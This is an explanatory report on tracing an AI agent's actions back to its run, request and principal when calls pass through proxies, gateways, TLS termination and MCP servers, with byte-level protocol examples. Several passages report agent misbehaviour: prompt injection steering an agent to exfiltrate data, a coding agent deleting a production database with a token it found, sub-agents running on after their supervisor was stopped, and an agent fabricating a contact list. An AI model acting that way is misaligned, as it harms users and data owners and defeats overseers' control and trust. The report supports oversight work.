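# Attributing an AI agent's actions when its outbound calls pass through a proxy or gateway

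## What must be known to attribute an agent's action?

Attributing an AI agent's action means linking an outside event, such as a deleted record or a sent email, to the running program that caused it, the instruction that set that program to work, and the person or organisation on whose authority it acted. Investigators of computer incidents have long faced a version of this problem, but agents complicate it. Many copies of the same agent can be active at once, and some last only minutes. Security guidance also advises companies to send all their agents' outbound traffic through one intermediate server, so the receiving side records only that server's address. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that after an agent causes harm, an investigator has to establish which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It describes the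 technical frameworks for doing this as still at an early stage.

### Agents, tool calls and connections

An AI agent here means a large language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes its operation as a loop in which the model plans the next step, the surrounding software (the "harness") turns that plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. An agent run is one running instance of this loop from start to finish, and it may serve one or more requests. A run may also start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of the task.

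The model itself only generates text. It affects other systems when it outputs a tool call, which names a tool (such as a function that queries a database) and the values to pass to it, and the harness executes that call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on when an agent may act on someone's behalf, defines a tool call broadly, as any request made through the model that causes a system outside it to read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. A call to a tool that edits a local file produces no network traffic, while a single call to a tool that runs a script may contact several outside services.

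An agent normally contacts an outside service over a connection, a two-way channel for data between two machines. Each end has an IP address, the number networks use to deliver data to that machine, and a port, a number that separates the machine's simultaneous conversations. A connection's source address is the IP address and port it appears to the receiver to come from. Servers commonly record it in a log, where each entry describes one event and gives its time. A log entry can contain only information available to the program that wrote it, so a web service can log what arrived over the connection but not what happened at the other end before the request was sent.

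### Why agents' traffic passes through a gateway

A gateway is a server that all outbound calls from an operator's agents must pass through. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agents. The gateway opens its own connection to the destination for the agent, so the destination records the gateway's public address, called its egress address.

Anthropic's guide to the secure deployment of its coding agent, Claude Code, gives several reasons to route an agent's traffic through a gateway. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows paths its programmers fixed in advance, an agent generates its actions as it runs, and text it reads in a file or on a web page can steer them (prompt injection). Network rules outside the agent's control apply whatever the model produces, so if a malicious file instructs the agent to send customer data to an unknown server, the gateway can block the request.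 The gateway can also hold the operator's API keys, the secret strings that identify the operator to outside services, and add them to outgoing requests, so that the agent never handles a key and cannot leak it. Because all requests pass through the gateway, the operator can log them there. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends a private network whose firewall blocks all outbound traffic except through the gateway.

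CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, gives an example of a boundary of this kind built from two common components. The web server NGINX carries and restricts the agent's traffic in both directions, and the monitoring toolkit OpenTelemetry supplies the audit record.

A gateway gives the operator a single place to record every call, but the destination can no longer distinguish agents by address. If the gateway also adds the same API key to every agent's requests, the destination cannot distinguish them by account either.

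### Three runs behind one address

In this example, an operator has three agent runs. R1 is on host 10.0.4.11, while R2 and R3 share host 10.0.4.12. (Addresses that begin with 10 are private and work only inside an organisation's own network.) All three call api.example.com, an outside service that keeps order records, through the egress address 203.0.113.10. At 14:03:07 UTC the service logs a DELETE, the standard web command for removing something, for order 4711. R3 sent it while working on a request from a user named Chen.

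The service's log entry contains the time, the source address 203.0.113.10 with its port, the command and the order number. If the service requires a login, the entry may also contain the account whose key came with the request. The entry does not include R3, host 10.0.4.12 or Chen. If R1 or R2 had sent the same command at that second, the entry could have differed only in the port, which belongs to the gateway.

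Removing the gateway would not by itself show which of R1, R2 and R3 made the call. If the service were on the operator's own network and R3 called it directly, the log would contain 10.0.4.12, which rules out R1 but not R2. Connections from R2 and R3 would have different ports, but using the ports to distinguish them requires a record from the host of which program held which port at 14:03:07.

The evidence also becomes less reliable over time. Many operators run agents in containers, isolated environments that share a host and can start and stop within seconds. A container often gets its address from a pool, and once it stops, another container can get the same address. An auditor who looks up the address a week later may find a different agent there, or nothing. Surapani and colleagues list agents' short lifespan among the properties that distinguish them from the automated accounts companies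 already manage, because a planner or worker agent disappears while the effects of its actions remain.

On the public internet, IP addresses became less reliable for identifying people long before anyone deployed such agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (2011) explains that too few IPv4 addresses remained to give each subscriber one, so internet providers were turning to shared addresses. By 2017, the European police agency Europol wanted to end carrier-grade NAT, the large-scale form of this sharing. ISPreview (2017) reported that one remedy under discussion was to make providers log source port numbers. With the port and an exact time, a provider can distinguish customers who share an address. However, this identifies only a subscriber's line or a machine, not which program opened the connection or why.

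### The levels of attribution

A full attribution must cover six levels: the operator, the agent product, the agent run, any sub-agent, the originating request (the instruction from a person or program that led the agent to act) and the principal (the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted). Reid and colleagues make a coarser distinction between causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised it). Separating the six levels is useful because an investigator can have firm evidence at one level and none at the next.

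In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, though the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the request carried a valid token, which the agent had found on the user's machine. Railway's interface accepted the request as it would have accepted a command from the customer's keyboard or from an automated build process. Railway could therefore tie the request to a customer, but nothing in the token indicated that an agent was acting, or which agent it was. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

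Few agents make themselves easy to recognise. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 deployed agents but did not test them experimentally. According to Gizmodo, 21 of them gave users and third parties no notice that they were AI, and only seven published stable identifying strings and IP address ranges that a website could check.

Even when a log contains a product name, the name doesn't identify which run of the product acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The logs contain an agent's name, down to the build number. Nobody can tell from that name whether the agent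 was created just for the intrusion or had long been working for an outside mapping service, let alone who its user was. The agent also supplied the name itself, and impersonation is easy.

Identifying the main run may not be enough to find the sub-agent. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an operator terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unnoticed. If one of them sends a request an hour later, a register that lists only main runs will show no active run at that time, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that none of the operator's agents sent it. Their remedy includes identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical instances.

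The same report describes a case in which it was clear which agent had acted but not what had led to the action. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the name of a mailing-list export. Another agent, OpenAI's o3, had asked it to look up a list of 93 contacts, which o3 had made up. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it. Knowing which agent created the file explains only part of what happened. Reid and colleagues note that better records help where the chain of events is incomplete or its decisive step is hard to identify. Where harm came from the interaction of many individually reasonable steps, there is no decisive step, and investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

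The author of a request is not always the principal. A customer who asks a company's service agent for a refund makes the original request, but the company holds the authority to pay refunds. Operators can also lose the link to the principal in their own records, for instance when an agent works through an account that several people share, or serves several people and nobody logs whose task it was working on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the question of whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed it. Attribution supplies facts for that decision but cannot settle it, since two people may agree on every entry in the logs and still disagree about who should answer for the damage.

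Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers, numbered in the order in which authority passes down:

| Layer | Party | Part in the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Starts or limits the task; source of legitimate authority |
| 1 | Operator | Configures the agent, sets policy, provides credentials |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | Interprets the task, chooses tools, starts sub-agents |
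| 3 | Sub-agents | Carry out parts of the task |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | Services, databases and files on which the action takes effect |

They apply the word "principal" to all five, though it ordinarily means only the person or organisation behind the agent. The layers trace authority, not the layout of the network. A gateway therefore has no layer of its own, and a request's passing through it does not by itself show who delegated what to whom. The layers need not form a single chain, because agents can split tasks and merge the results.

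The scheme's practical use is to check that every action at layer 4 leads back to something a person at layer 0 delegated. Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when a call carries a valid credential and passes every formal check but can't be traced to a task that a human authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. That inference goes too far. The remaining 72% may include organisations that can trace actions in most of their environments, so the figure is better evidence that complete tracing is uncommon.

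Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They want thick identity so that the law can give AI systems incentives directly. An auditor reading logs doesn't need it. R2 and R3 may run the same model under the same instructions, with the same goals, and a distinct run identifier in the right log would still tell them apart.

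### The auditor's questions about order 4711

An auditor who starts from the service's entry for 14:03:07 has to fill in the following.

| Question | Answer in the example | What the service's entry offers |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator? | The company that runs the gateway | A lead, through the address or the account |
| Which agent product? | The one of which R3 is a run | Nothing, unless the request named it |
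| Which run? | R3 | Nothing |
| Which sub-agent, if any? | R3 itself, or an agent that R3 started | Nothing |
| Which originating request? | Chen's | Nothing |
| Which principal? | Chen, if Chen had authority over the order | Nothing beyond the account |

Even the operator may not be identifiable from the IP address, because a public address register may name the cloud provider that rents 203.0.113.10 to the company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing an agent's observed behaviour to its operator as a separate, unsolved problem.

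The auditor also wants to know why R3 sent the DELETE while working on Chen's request, which the table would not show even if every row were correct. Chen may have asked for the deletion, the model may have misread a request for something else, or a document that R3 opened may have contained an instruction to delete the order. In each case the service receives the same command from the same address, and the operator's records may list the same run and the same user.

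## How does a proxy replace the source address?

When R3 deletes order 4711 through the gateway, R3's connection ends at the gateway, which passes the data to api.example.com over a second connection of its own. No packets from R3's host reach api.example.com. A server that does this for clients inside a network is a forward proxy.

### Two connections

Most agent traffic uses TCP, the protocol that carries a reliable stream of bytes between two programs. The operating system at each end identifies a connection by four values: its own address and port, and those of the other end (the peer). In this example, the gateway's internal address is 10.0.4.2 and the service's address is 198.51.100.7. R3's connection to the gateway runs from 10.0.4.12, port 40112, to 10.0.4.2. The gateway's connection to the service runs from 203.0.113.10, port 51734, to 198.51.100.7, port 443, the usual port for encrypted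 web traffic.

The gateway opens its connection by sending a first packet to the service. The service's operating system replies to the source address on that packet, and the gateway confirms. The web server then receives the connection. When it writes its log, it requests the peer's address from the operating system, which returns 203.0.113.10, port 51734. If the gateway put R3's address on the first packet instead, the service's reply would go to a private address and the connection would never open.

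Proxies can form a chain. *HTTP Semantics*, the current Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for the web's protocol, gives the example of a request that passes through three intermediaries and therefore over four separate connections. The destination's operating system has information about only the last connection. The standard uses "gateway" only for a server in front of a destination, also called a reverse proxy, whereas the gateway in this report is in front of the agents.

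### How address translation differs

Network address translation (NAT), which home routers and internet providers use to share public addresses, produces a similar log entry at the destination, but does so by editing packets. If R3's host called the service through a NAT device, the host and the service would share a single TCP connection. The device would replace the source address 10.0.4.12 and port 40112 on each outgoing packet with its own public address and a port it chose, then reverse the change on each reply. It would keep this mapping in a table for as long as the connection lasted.

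Behind NAT, R3's operating system lists the service as its peer, but with a proxy it lists the gateway, and only the proxy request contains the service's name. A NAT device also works without the agent's cooperation, while an ordinary proxy needs a client that has the proxy's address and can use its protocol.

Many networks combine the two. A gateway in a cloud network may have only a private address and reach the internet through the provider's NAT. In that case 203.0.113.10 belongs to the NAT device, which may also change the port. The gateway's log then contains neither the address nor the port that the service recorded, so an auditor also needs the NAT device's records.

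An interception proxy, also called a transparent proxy, redirects packets without the client's knowledge and answers the connection itself in place of the service. The IETF notes that companies use such proxies inside firewalls to enforce their network policies. R3's operating system would still list the service as the connection's peer, even though the proxy had answered.

### A SOCKS5 exchange, byte by byte

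SOCKS is a protocol for asking a proxy to open a connection to any destination, whatever kind of data will follow. Leech, Ganis and colleagues (1996), in *SOCKS Protocol Version 5*, define the version in general use, SOCKS5. R3 first opens a TCP connection to the gateway, by convention on port 1080. If the gateway requires a login, the two sides then exchange these messages, here in hexadecimal notation:

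| Message | Sender | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | R3 | `05 02 00 02` | Version 5; two login methods on offer: none (`00`) and user name with password (`02`) |
| Choice of method | Gateway | `05 02` | Version 5; user name with password |
| Request | R3 | `05 01 00 03 0F 61 70 69 2E 65 78 61 6D 70 6C 65 2E 63 6F 6D 01 BB` | Version 5; CONNECT; a reserved byte; a domain name follows; it has 15 characters; "api.example.com"; port 443 |
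| Reply | Gateway | `05 00 00 01 CB 00 71 0A CA 16` | Version 5; success; a reserved byte; an IPv4 address follows; 203.0.113.10; port 51734 |

If the gateway accepts none of the methods R3 offers, it replies `FF` and R3 must close the connection. Otherwise, R3 sends its user name and password in a short exchange, defined in a separate document, and then sends its request. After a successful reply, the gateway copies bytes in both directions, and R3 can begin encrypted communication with the service.

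The request has six fields: version, command, a reserved byte, address type, destination address and destination port. None of them holds the client's address or identity. The gateway doesn't need such a field because it can get R3's address from its operating system, and Leech and colleagues expect a SOCKS server to consider that address when deciding whether to allow a request. All four messages, and the login, travel only between R3 and the gateway, so the first bytes the service receives are the first bytes of R3's own data.

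R3's data may still contain clues about the source. A SOCKS proxy does not change the data it relays, so if a mail program identifies its host by an internal name when it connects to a mail server, the server receives that name. Such details depend on the program and are easy to falsify.

How R3 writes the destination affects what the gateway can log. With address type `03`, as in the table, R3 sends a host name and the gateway looks up the IP address. With type `01`, R3 looks up the address itself and sends only the four-byte result, which many unrelated websites may share. The command-line tool curl has options for both. An operator who wants host names in the gateway's log should therefore require clients to send them.

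SOCKS5 has two other commands, BIND and UDP ASSOCIATE. A client uses BIND to have the proxy accept a connection from outside, which some older file-transfer software needs. It uses UDP ASSOCIATE to have the proxy relay datagrams, which are single packets sent without a connection. Each datagram from the client carries its own destination, so one association can reach many services. A log with one entry per association would omit most of them.

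### What the SOCKS reply contains in practice

The reply ends with an address and a port, called BND.ADDR and BND.PORT. For a CONNECT request, Leech and colleagues define them as the address and port that the proxy uses to reach the destination. If the gateway fills them in correctly, R3 receives 203.0.113.10 and port 51734, the source address and port of the connection that reaches the service. If the harness software logged this reply, the agent's record would contain the same port as the service's record.

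Common software often leaves the fields empty. OpenSSH, the most widely used program for remote login, includes a SOCKS server that sends a client's traffic through an encrypted connection to another machine, which then contacts the destination. The NetBSD operating system's copy of the relevant OpenSSH code, *channels.c*, puts the address 0.0.0.0 and port 0 in every successful SOCKS5 reply. The program prepares this reply before it asks the remote machine to open the onward connection, so the connection has no port yet.

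The same code accepts only clients that offer to connect without a login, although the standard requires support for a stronger method, GSSAPI. It therefore never receives a user name that could distinguish R2 from R3. It does send the client's address and port when it requests the onward connection from the remote machine, which can log them but does not pass them on. If the client has no network address, the program substitutes 127.0.0.1 and port 65535, which a comment in the code describes as fake.

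PuTTY, a remote-login program popular on Windows, once copied the destination's address into its replies to clients. Some clients expected an IPv4 address there and misjudged the reply's length when they received a domain name. Nevins (2003), one of PuTTY's developers, called the copying "clearly wrong" and replaced the address with zeros. He explained that he followed OpenSSH's practice because PuTTY did not have enough information to fill in the fields correctly.

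A failure reply that contains a wrong address can be more misleading than an empty one. A user of a little-used SOCKS server found that every failed connection returned the address 253.127.0.0 and port 2897, whatever the destination, according to the SourceForge bug report *Bad data on failed version 5 response*. curl's error message gave that address as the place it could not reach. An auditor who found the message in an agent's log could waste time looking for a machine that had nothing to do with the call.

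These examples cover only a few programs, and dedicated SOCKS servers may do better. An operator can test a gateway by comparing its replies with the records of a server the operator controls. Even when a reply is correct, the destination will see a different port if a NAT device beyond the gateway changes it.

### HTTP CONNECT

HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and most online services use, has its own way to request a tunnel, a proxied connection whose bytes the proxy relays without reading the encrypted content. R3 connects to the gateway and sends:

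```
CONNECT api.example.com:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com:443
Proxy-Authorization: basic aGVsbG86d29ybGQ=
```

The first line contains only a host name and port. *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) forbids the client to send any more of the web address there, so the path to order 4711 does not appear. The last line holds R3's credentials for the gateway. The string, an example from the IETF's standard, is a reversible encoding of "hello:world", so anyone who can read the line can recover the password.

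The gateway opens its own TCP connection to the service, or passes the CONNECT request to a further proxy if its configuration requires one. It then returns a success code from 200 to 299. After that response, the IETF requires the gateway to forward data blindly in both directions until one side closes the connection. The standard response has no equivalent of BND.ADDR and BND.PORT, so R3 does not receive the port number the gateway used.

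The service receives neither the CONNECT request nor the proxy credentials. The Proxy-Authorization header field applies only to the next proxy that asked for a login, which consumes it, though cooperating proxies may pass it to each other. Giving each agent run its own proxy login therefore improves the gateway's records but not the service's.

Inside the tunnel, R3 and the service set up TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. The gateway can log R3's address, the host name, the port, the tunnel's opening and closing times and the number of bytes, but the encryption hides whether R3 read or deleted an order.

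Such an entry can also cover many requests, because HTTP lets a client send them over one connection. If R3 kept the tunnel open for ten minutes, the gateway would have one entry for everything R3 sent through it in that time. HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 also let a client use a connection for any host that the server's certificate covers, under conditions in the standard. R3 could open a tunnel to api.example.com and then send a request for another host over it, and the gateway's log would contain only api.example.com.

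With a tunnel, the service has one clue to the software behind the gateway. TLS starts with a message in which the client lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send recognisably different lists. The tunnel passes this message from the agent's software to the service unchanged. The service might use the list to tell a Python script from a browser, but R1, R2 and R3 run the same software and would send much the same list.

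CONNECT can also carry traffic other than web traffic. The IETF warns that a proxy that accepts any port could relay spam, because a request for port 25 leads to a mail server. The recipient would record the gateway's address, 203.0.113.10, and any complaint would go to whoever holds that address. In the standard, the IETF therefore advises that proxies allow only a limited set of ports or destinations.

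### Plain HTTP forwarding

For an unencrypted web address, which begins with http:// instead of https://, the client needs no tunnel. It sends its request to the proxy with the full address in the first line:

```
DELETE http://api.example.com/orders/4711 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
```

The gateway reads this, connects to the service and writes a new request:

```
DELETE /orders/4711 HTTP/1.1
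Host: api.example.com
```

Fielding and colleagues require a request to a proxy to contain the full address, and a request to the destination to contain only the path. The proxy must replace the client's Host line with one built from the address it received, and put its own protocol version in the first line. The proxy thus composes the message the service receives and opens the connection that carries it.

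Most of the content still comes from R3. The IETF forbids a proxy to change the path or the query (the part of a web address after a question mark), apart from small adjustments the protocol requires, and expects it to forward header fields it doesn't recognise. A header that names the agent's software would normally get through. The proxy removes fields meant only for its connection with R3, including the proxy login it has used. It may also add fields about the route or the original client, but whether those fields are reliable is a separate question.

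A tunnel gives each agent connection its own connection to the service, but forwarding may not. A forwarding gateway may keep a connection to the service open and use it for requests from several agents. R1's request to read an order and R3's request to delete one could then reach the service from the same port, seconds apart. Because the port in the service's log may correspond to several agent connections, a record of which port the gateway used is not enough to separate the requests.

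A gateway can answer a request for information without contacting the service, by returning a stored response to an earlier identical request. The gateway's log will then contain a request that the service never received. A stored response cannot explain a DELETE missing from the service's log, because the standard does not allow proxies to store and reuse responses to that command.

### TLS termination

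Few services that accept orders or payments still allow unencrypted requests. To read encrypted requests, a gateway must perform TLS termination, which means it decrypts the agent's connection and opens a separate encrypted connection to the destination.

TLS exists partly to prevent strangers from doing this. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a cryptographic key. The client accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to one of its trust anchors, the authorities it has been set up to believe. The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the trust anchors on hosts 10.0.4.11 and 10.0.4.12. A call then proceeds as follows:

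1. R3 sends its CONNECT request, and the gateway answers as if it had opened a tunnel.
2. R3 starts TLS. The gateway presents a certificate for api.example.com that the operator's own authority has signed, and R3 accepts it.
3. R3 sends the DELETE. The gateway decrypts it and can check it, log it, change it or add an API key.
4. The gateway opens its own TLS connection to the service, or uses one it already has, checks the service's real certificate and sends the request.
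5. The service's response returns by the same two stages.

If the agent's software allows it, the operator can instead enter the gateway's web address as the address of the service. The gateway then needs a certificate only for its own name. Either way, the gateway must be able to read and rewrite requests in order to add API keys to them, as Anthropic recommends.

The service receives the connection from the same egress address as with a tunnel, but the opening TLS message now comes from the gateway's software, so it no longer gives a clue about the agent's software. The gateway gains much more information than the service loses, because it can log the DELETE, the path, the exact time and the response code. The response code matters to an auditor because, under the IETF's definitions, 204 means that the service has carried out the deletion, while 202 means only that it has accepted the request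 and will probably carry it out.

### A gateway for tool calls

Some gateways handle tool calls instead of connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol by which agents call external tools and data sources, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. R3's harness would delete the order by sending a message that calls the tool `delete_order` with the argument 4711. An MCP gateway acts as the server to the agent and as the agent to the real server. It receives R3's message, checks whether R3 may use that tool, and issues a new call with its own credentials.

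The MCP server then turns the call into whatever the service requires, here a DELETE for `/orders/4711`. The call now uses three connections: from R3 to the MCP gateway, from the gateway to the MCP server, and from the MCP server to the service. The service logs the source address of the MCP server, or of a proxy between the MCP server and the service. If another company runs the MCP server, that address may have no connection with the operator. In the example the service logged 203.0.113.10, so an MCP server would have had to send its own traffic through the operator's gateway.

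An MCP gateway's log is in some ways easier to interpret than a web proxy's because it records the requested operation, such as `delete_order`, in the terms the agent used. However, the log does not show what the MCP server did with the call. One tool call may produce ten web requests or none, and a faulty MCP server could delete a different order from the one R3 named. Each MCP message also has an identifier for matching it with its response, but a gateway that issues a new call can assign a new identifier, so the identifiers on either side of the gateway may differ.

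### What each party can see and log

The table applies when the encrypted calls succeed and each party logs everything it can read. "Service key" means the API key or token that the service checks.

| Arrangement | Party | Addresses | Host name | Method and path | Body | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCKS5 tunnel with TLS inside | Agent | Its own and the gateway's; egress address and port if the reply contains them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key |
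| | Gateway | Both ends of both connections | If the agent sends a name | No | No | Gateway login |
| | Destination | Egress address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service key |
| HTTP CONNECT tunnel with TLS inside | Agent | Its own and the gateway's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key |
| | Gateway | Both ends of both connections | Yes, as given in the CONNECT request | No | No | Gateway login |
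| | Destination | Egress address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service key |
| Plain HTTP forwarding | Agent | Its own and the gateway's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key unless the gateway adds it |
| | Gateway | Both ends of both connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key |
| | Destination | Egress address and port, possibly shared by several agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service key |
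| TLS termination | Agent | Its own and the gateway's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key unless the gateway adds it |
| | Gateway | Both ends of both connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gateway login, service key |
| | Destination | Egress address and port, possibly shared by several agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service key |
| MCP gateway | Agent | Its own and the gateway's | The gateway's | Tool name only | Tool arguments and result | Gateway login |
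| | Gateway | Its connections with the agent and the MCP server | The MCP server's | Tool name only | Tool arguments and result | Gateway login, its key for the MCP server |
| | MCP server | Its connections with the gateway and the service | The service's | Tool name and web request | Yes | The gateway's key, service key |
| | Destination | Address of the MCP server or its proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Service key |

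If a NAT device stands between the gateway and the internet, the gateway's view of its outgoing connection stops at that device.

A gateway that tunnels traffic can record connections but not the requests inside them, which a gateway can record if it terminates TLS. For order 4711, a tunnelling gateway could show that host 10.0.4.12 had a connection open to the service at 14:03:07. If R2 also had one open, the gateway's log alone would not show which of the two carried the DELETE. A terminating gateway could show which agent connection the DELETE arrived on, but not which program on the host held that connection, unless R2 and R3 log in to the gateway under different names.

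### What TLS termination costs

A terminating gateway holds the readable text of every request and response, including passwords, customer data and API keys. An intruder who takes it over can read all the agents' traffic and send requests in their name, whereas taking over a tunnelling gateway mainly reveals who contacted whom. The IETF describes intermediaries as "no more trustworthy than the people and policies under which they operate" and adds that HTTP cannot solve this problem.

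The operator's private certificate authority is also a target. An attacker who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to any machine that trusts the authority, if they can also intercept that machine's traffic. Only the agents' hosts should trust the authority, and the key needs stronger protection than the gateway's ordinary settings do.

Termination also moves the check on the service's identity from the agent to the gateway. R3 verifies only the gateway's certificate and relies on the gateway to verify the service's. If the gateway skips that check or accepts outdated encryption, R3 cannot detect this. Software that accepts only one particular certificate will refuse to connect, and a service that identifies clients by their certificates will receive the gateway's certificate or none.

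Such failures tempt administrators to switch off the agent's certificate checks. *HTTP Semantics* permits automated programs to offer that setting but warns that ignoring a server's identity leaves the connection open to attack. It also requires them to record certificate errors in an audit log if one exists. With the checks off, an attacker on the internal network could pose as the gateway and receive R3's credentials.

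The gateway's log reduces privacy for people who may not know the gateway exists, because it combines their activity across many services. Chen's requests to a health insurer, a bank and the order service would all appear in it, and the full web addresses alone may contain names or search terms. Replacing Chen's name with a code gives limited protection because, as the IETF points out, patterns of access can often reveal who is behind an entry.

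The same standard advises operators to delete personal information from logs once they no longer need it for security, auditing or fraud control. Attribution is a reason to keep it longer, because an affected outsider may complain months after the event. An operator can reduce this conflict by logging the method, path and response code but not bodies or keys. It can also terminate TLS only for services where an agent can delete something, publish something or make a payment, and tunnel the rest. If an agent does harm through a tunnelled service, the operator will have only connection records.

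## Can forwarding headers restore the lost address, and would it identify the agent?

A gateway that terminates TLS can read R3's request and add to it, so it can include the source address for the service. Web proxies commonly put this address in header fields, the named lines at the top of an HTTP request. A separate protocol passes the address along for connections whose content the proxy cannot read.

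### What the gateway would send

The most common of these fields is X-Forwarded-For. It holds a list, and each proxy adds to the end of it the address from which it received the request. The field grew out of practice and not out of a standard. Petersson and Nilsson (2014), in *Forwarded HTTP Extension*, defined an IETF replacement called Forwarded, with four parameters:

| Parameter | Content |
|---|---|
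| `for` | The client that made the request to the proxy |
| `by` | The proxy's own address on the side facing the client |
| `host` | The Host line as the proxy received it |
| `proto` | The protocol the client used, normally http or https |

If the example's gateway used every field available to it, the service would receive:

```
DELETE /orders/4711 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Via: 1.1 gateway-1
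X-Forwarded-For: 10.0.4.12
Forwarded: for="10.0.4.12:40112";by=10.0.4.2;host=api.example.com;proto=https
```

The egress address 203.0.113.10 is not in any of these lines because the service gets it from the connection itself. A second proxy would add its own group of parameters to Forwarded after a comma, so each proxy's values stay together. If the older X-Forwarded-For and X-Forwarded-By fields have several entries each, a reader cannot tell which entries belong to the same proxy.

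The `for` value can be an address, "unknown" or an obfuscated identifier. A proxy writes "unknown" if it cannot tell where the request came from, for instance because the process that sends the outgoing request has no access to the incoming connection. An obfuscated identifier is a made-up string that starts with an underscore, such as `_k7Qx2`. Petersson and Nilsson recommend this as the default, with a new random string for every request. The string means nothing to the service, but if the gateway logs which connection it made the string for, and the service logs the header, the operator can use the service's log entry to find R3's connection. For attribution, the string is better than the address because it identifies one request and reveals nothing about the internal network. An operator could also keep one string for a whole agent run, although Petersson and Nilsson advise against identifiers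 that outlast the client's IP address.

The Via field describes the proxies but not the client. Each entry contains a protocol version and a name for the proxy. According to http.dev, that name can be a pseudonym that hides the real host name. An early HTTP standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, advised proxies at a firewall to replace the names of internal hosts unless an administrator chose otherwise. In the example, the service would learn from Via that a proxy called gateway-1 handled the DELETE, which helps if the operator has several gateways behind one egress address, but the field contains nothing about R3. An auditor also cannot reliably match Via entries with Forwarded entries, because some proxies update only one of the two fields.

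### The PROXY protocol

A gateway that only tunnels R3's traffic cannot add any of these lines, because the request is inside the encryption. Tarreau (2010), in *The PROXY protocol*, offers a way around this for proxies that relay bytes without understanding them. The proxy sends one line of its own as soon as its connection opens, ahead of the client's data:

```
PROXY TCP4 10.0.4.12 198.51.100.7 40112 443
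```

The client's address, the destination's address and their two ports follow the address type. These are the values the service's operating system would have returned if R3 had connected directly. R3's encrypted exchange with the service starts after this line, so the method works even in a SOCKS or CONNECT tunnel.

Tarreau had seen such a proxy try to use header fields instead. A patch for Stunnel, a program that handles encryption in front of other servers, inserted X-Forwarded-For into only the first request on each connection. A log from such a system would contain a client's address for only some of that client's requests.

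The main obstacle is that the receiver has to expect the line. Tarreau forbids a server to guess whether one is present, because any client could then send a line with a false address. A single port therefore cannot serve both trusted proxies and the general public. Since api.example.com takes calls from all its customers on port 443, the operator would have to persuade the API's provider to open a separate port for the gateway. If the gateway sends the line to a server that doesn't expect it, the call fails. When Tarreau sent the opening bytes of the protocol's second, binary version to ordinary web servers, Apache closed the connection, and Nginx returned an error before closing it.

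The protocol is also unsuitable for a gateway that sends several agents' requests over one connection, because the receiver would attribute all of them to the address in the opening line. Since 2020, Tarreau's specification has let the binary version carry a unique connection identifier of up to 128 bytes. An auditor could use it to match connections across several proxies without looking up addresses and ports. In Tarreau's examples, the proxies and servers are under common management, so one administrator can configure both ends. This is rarely the case when an agent calls another company's service.

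### Why the address often stays inside

Many gateways could send the address but don't. Petersson and Nilsson say that proxies should leave the Forwarded header off by default, because internal addresses reveal how a network is laid out and a client's address may help identify a person. They also suggest that a proxy at the edge of a network delete entries added by proxies further in. Agent operators have similar reasons to withhold addresses. If every request carried an internal address, an outside service could count an operator's agent hosts and see which requests came from the same host.

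Default settings differ between products. Envoy's *HTTP header manipulation*, the documentation of a proxy common in cloud systems, states that Envoy leaves X-Forwarded-For unchanged unless an administrator configures it otherwise. Squid, a long-established open-source proxy, adds the client's address by default in versions up to 7. Its setting has five values:

| Setting | What Squid does with X-Forwarded-For | What the service learns about R3's address |
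|---|---|---|
| on (default) | Adds the client's address | 10.0.4.12, after anything R3 wrote there itself |
| off | Puts "unknown" in place of the address | Only that a proxy forwarded the request |
| transparent | Leaves the field as it is | Whatever R3 wrote, if anything |
| delete | Removes the field | Nothing |
| truncate | Removes existing entries and adds the client's address | 10.0.4.12 alone |

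Squid's documentation marks the setting as unavailable in version 8, so an operator who upgrades should check what the gateway sends afterwards.

The address can also get lost in a tool call. If R3 deletes the order through an MCP server, that server composes a new web request. Petersson and Nilsson advise proxies to keep the Forwarded field on an outgoing request that directly results from an incoming one, and the DELETE would be such a request. But the MCP server's developer would have to write code to copy the field.

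### Which entries a receiver can trust

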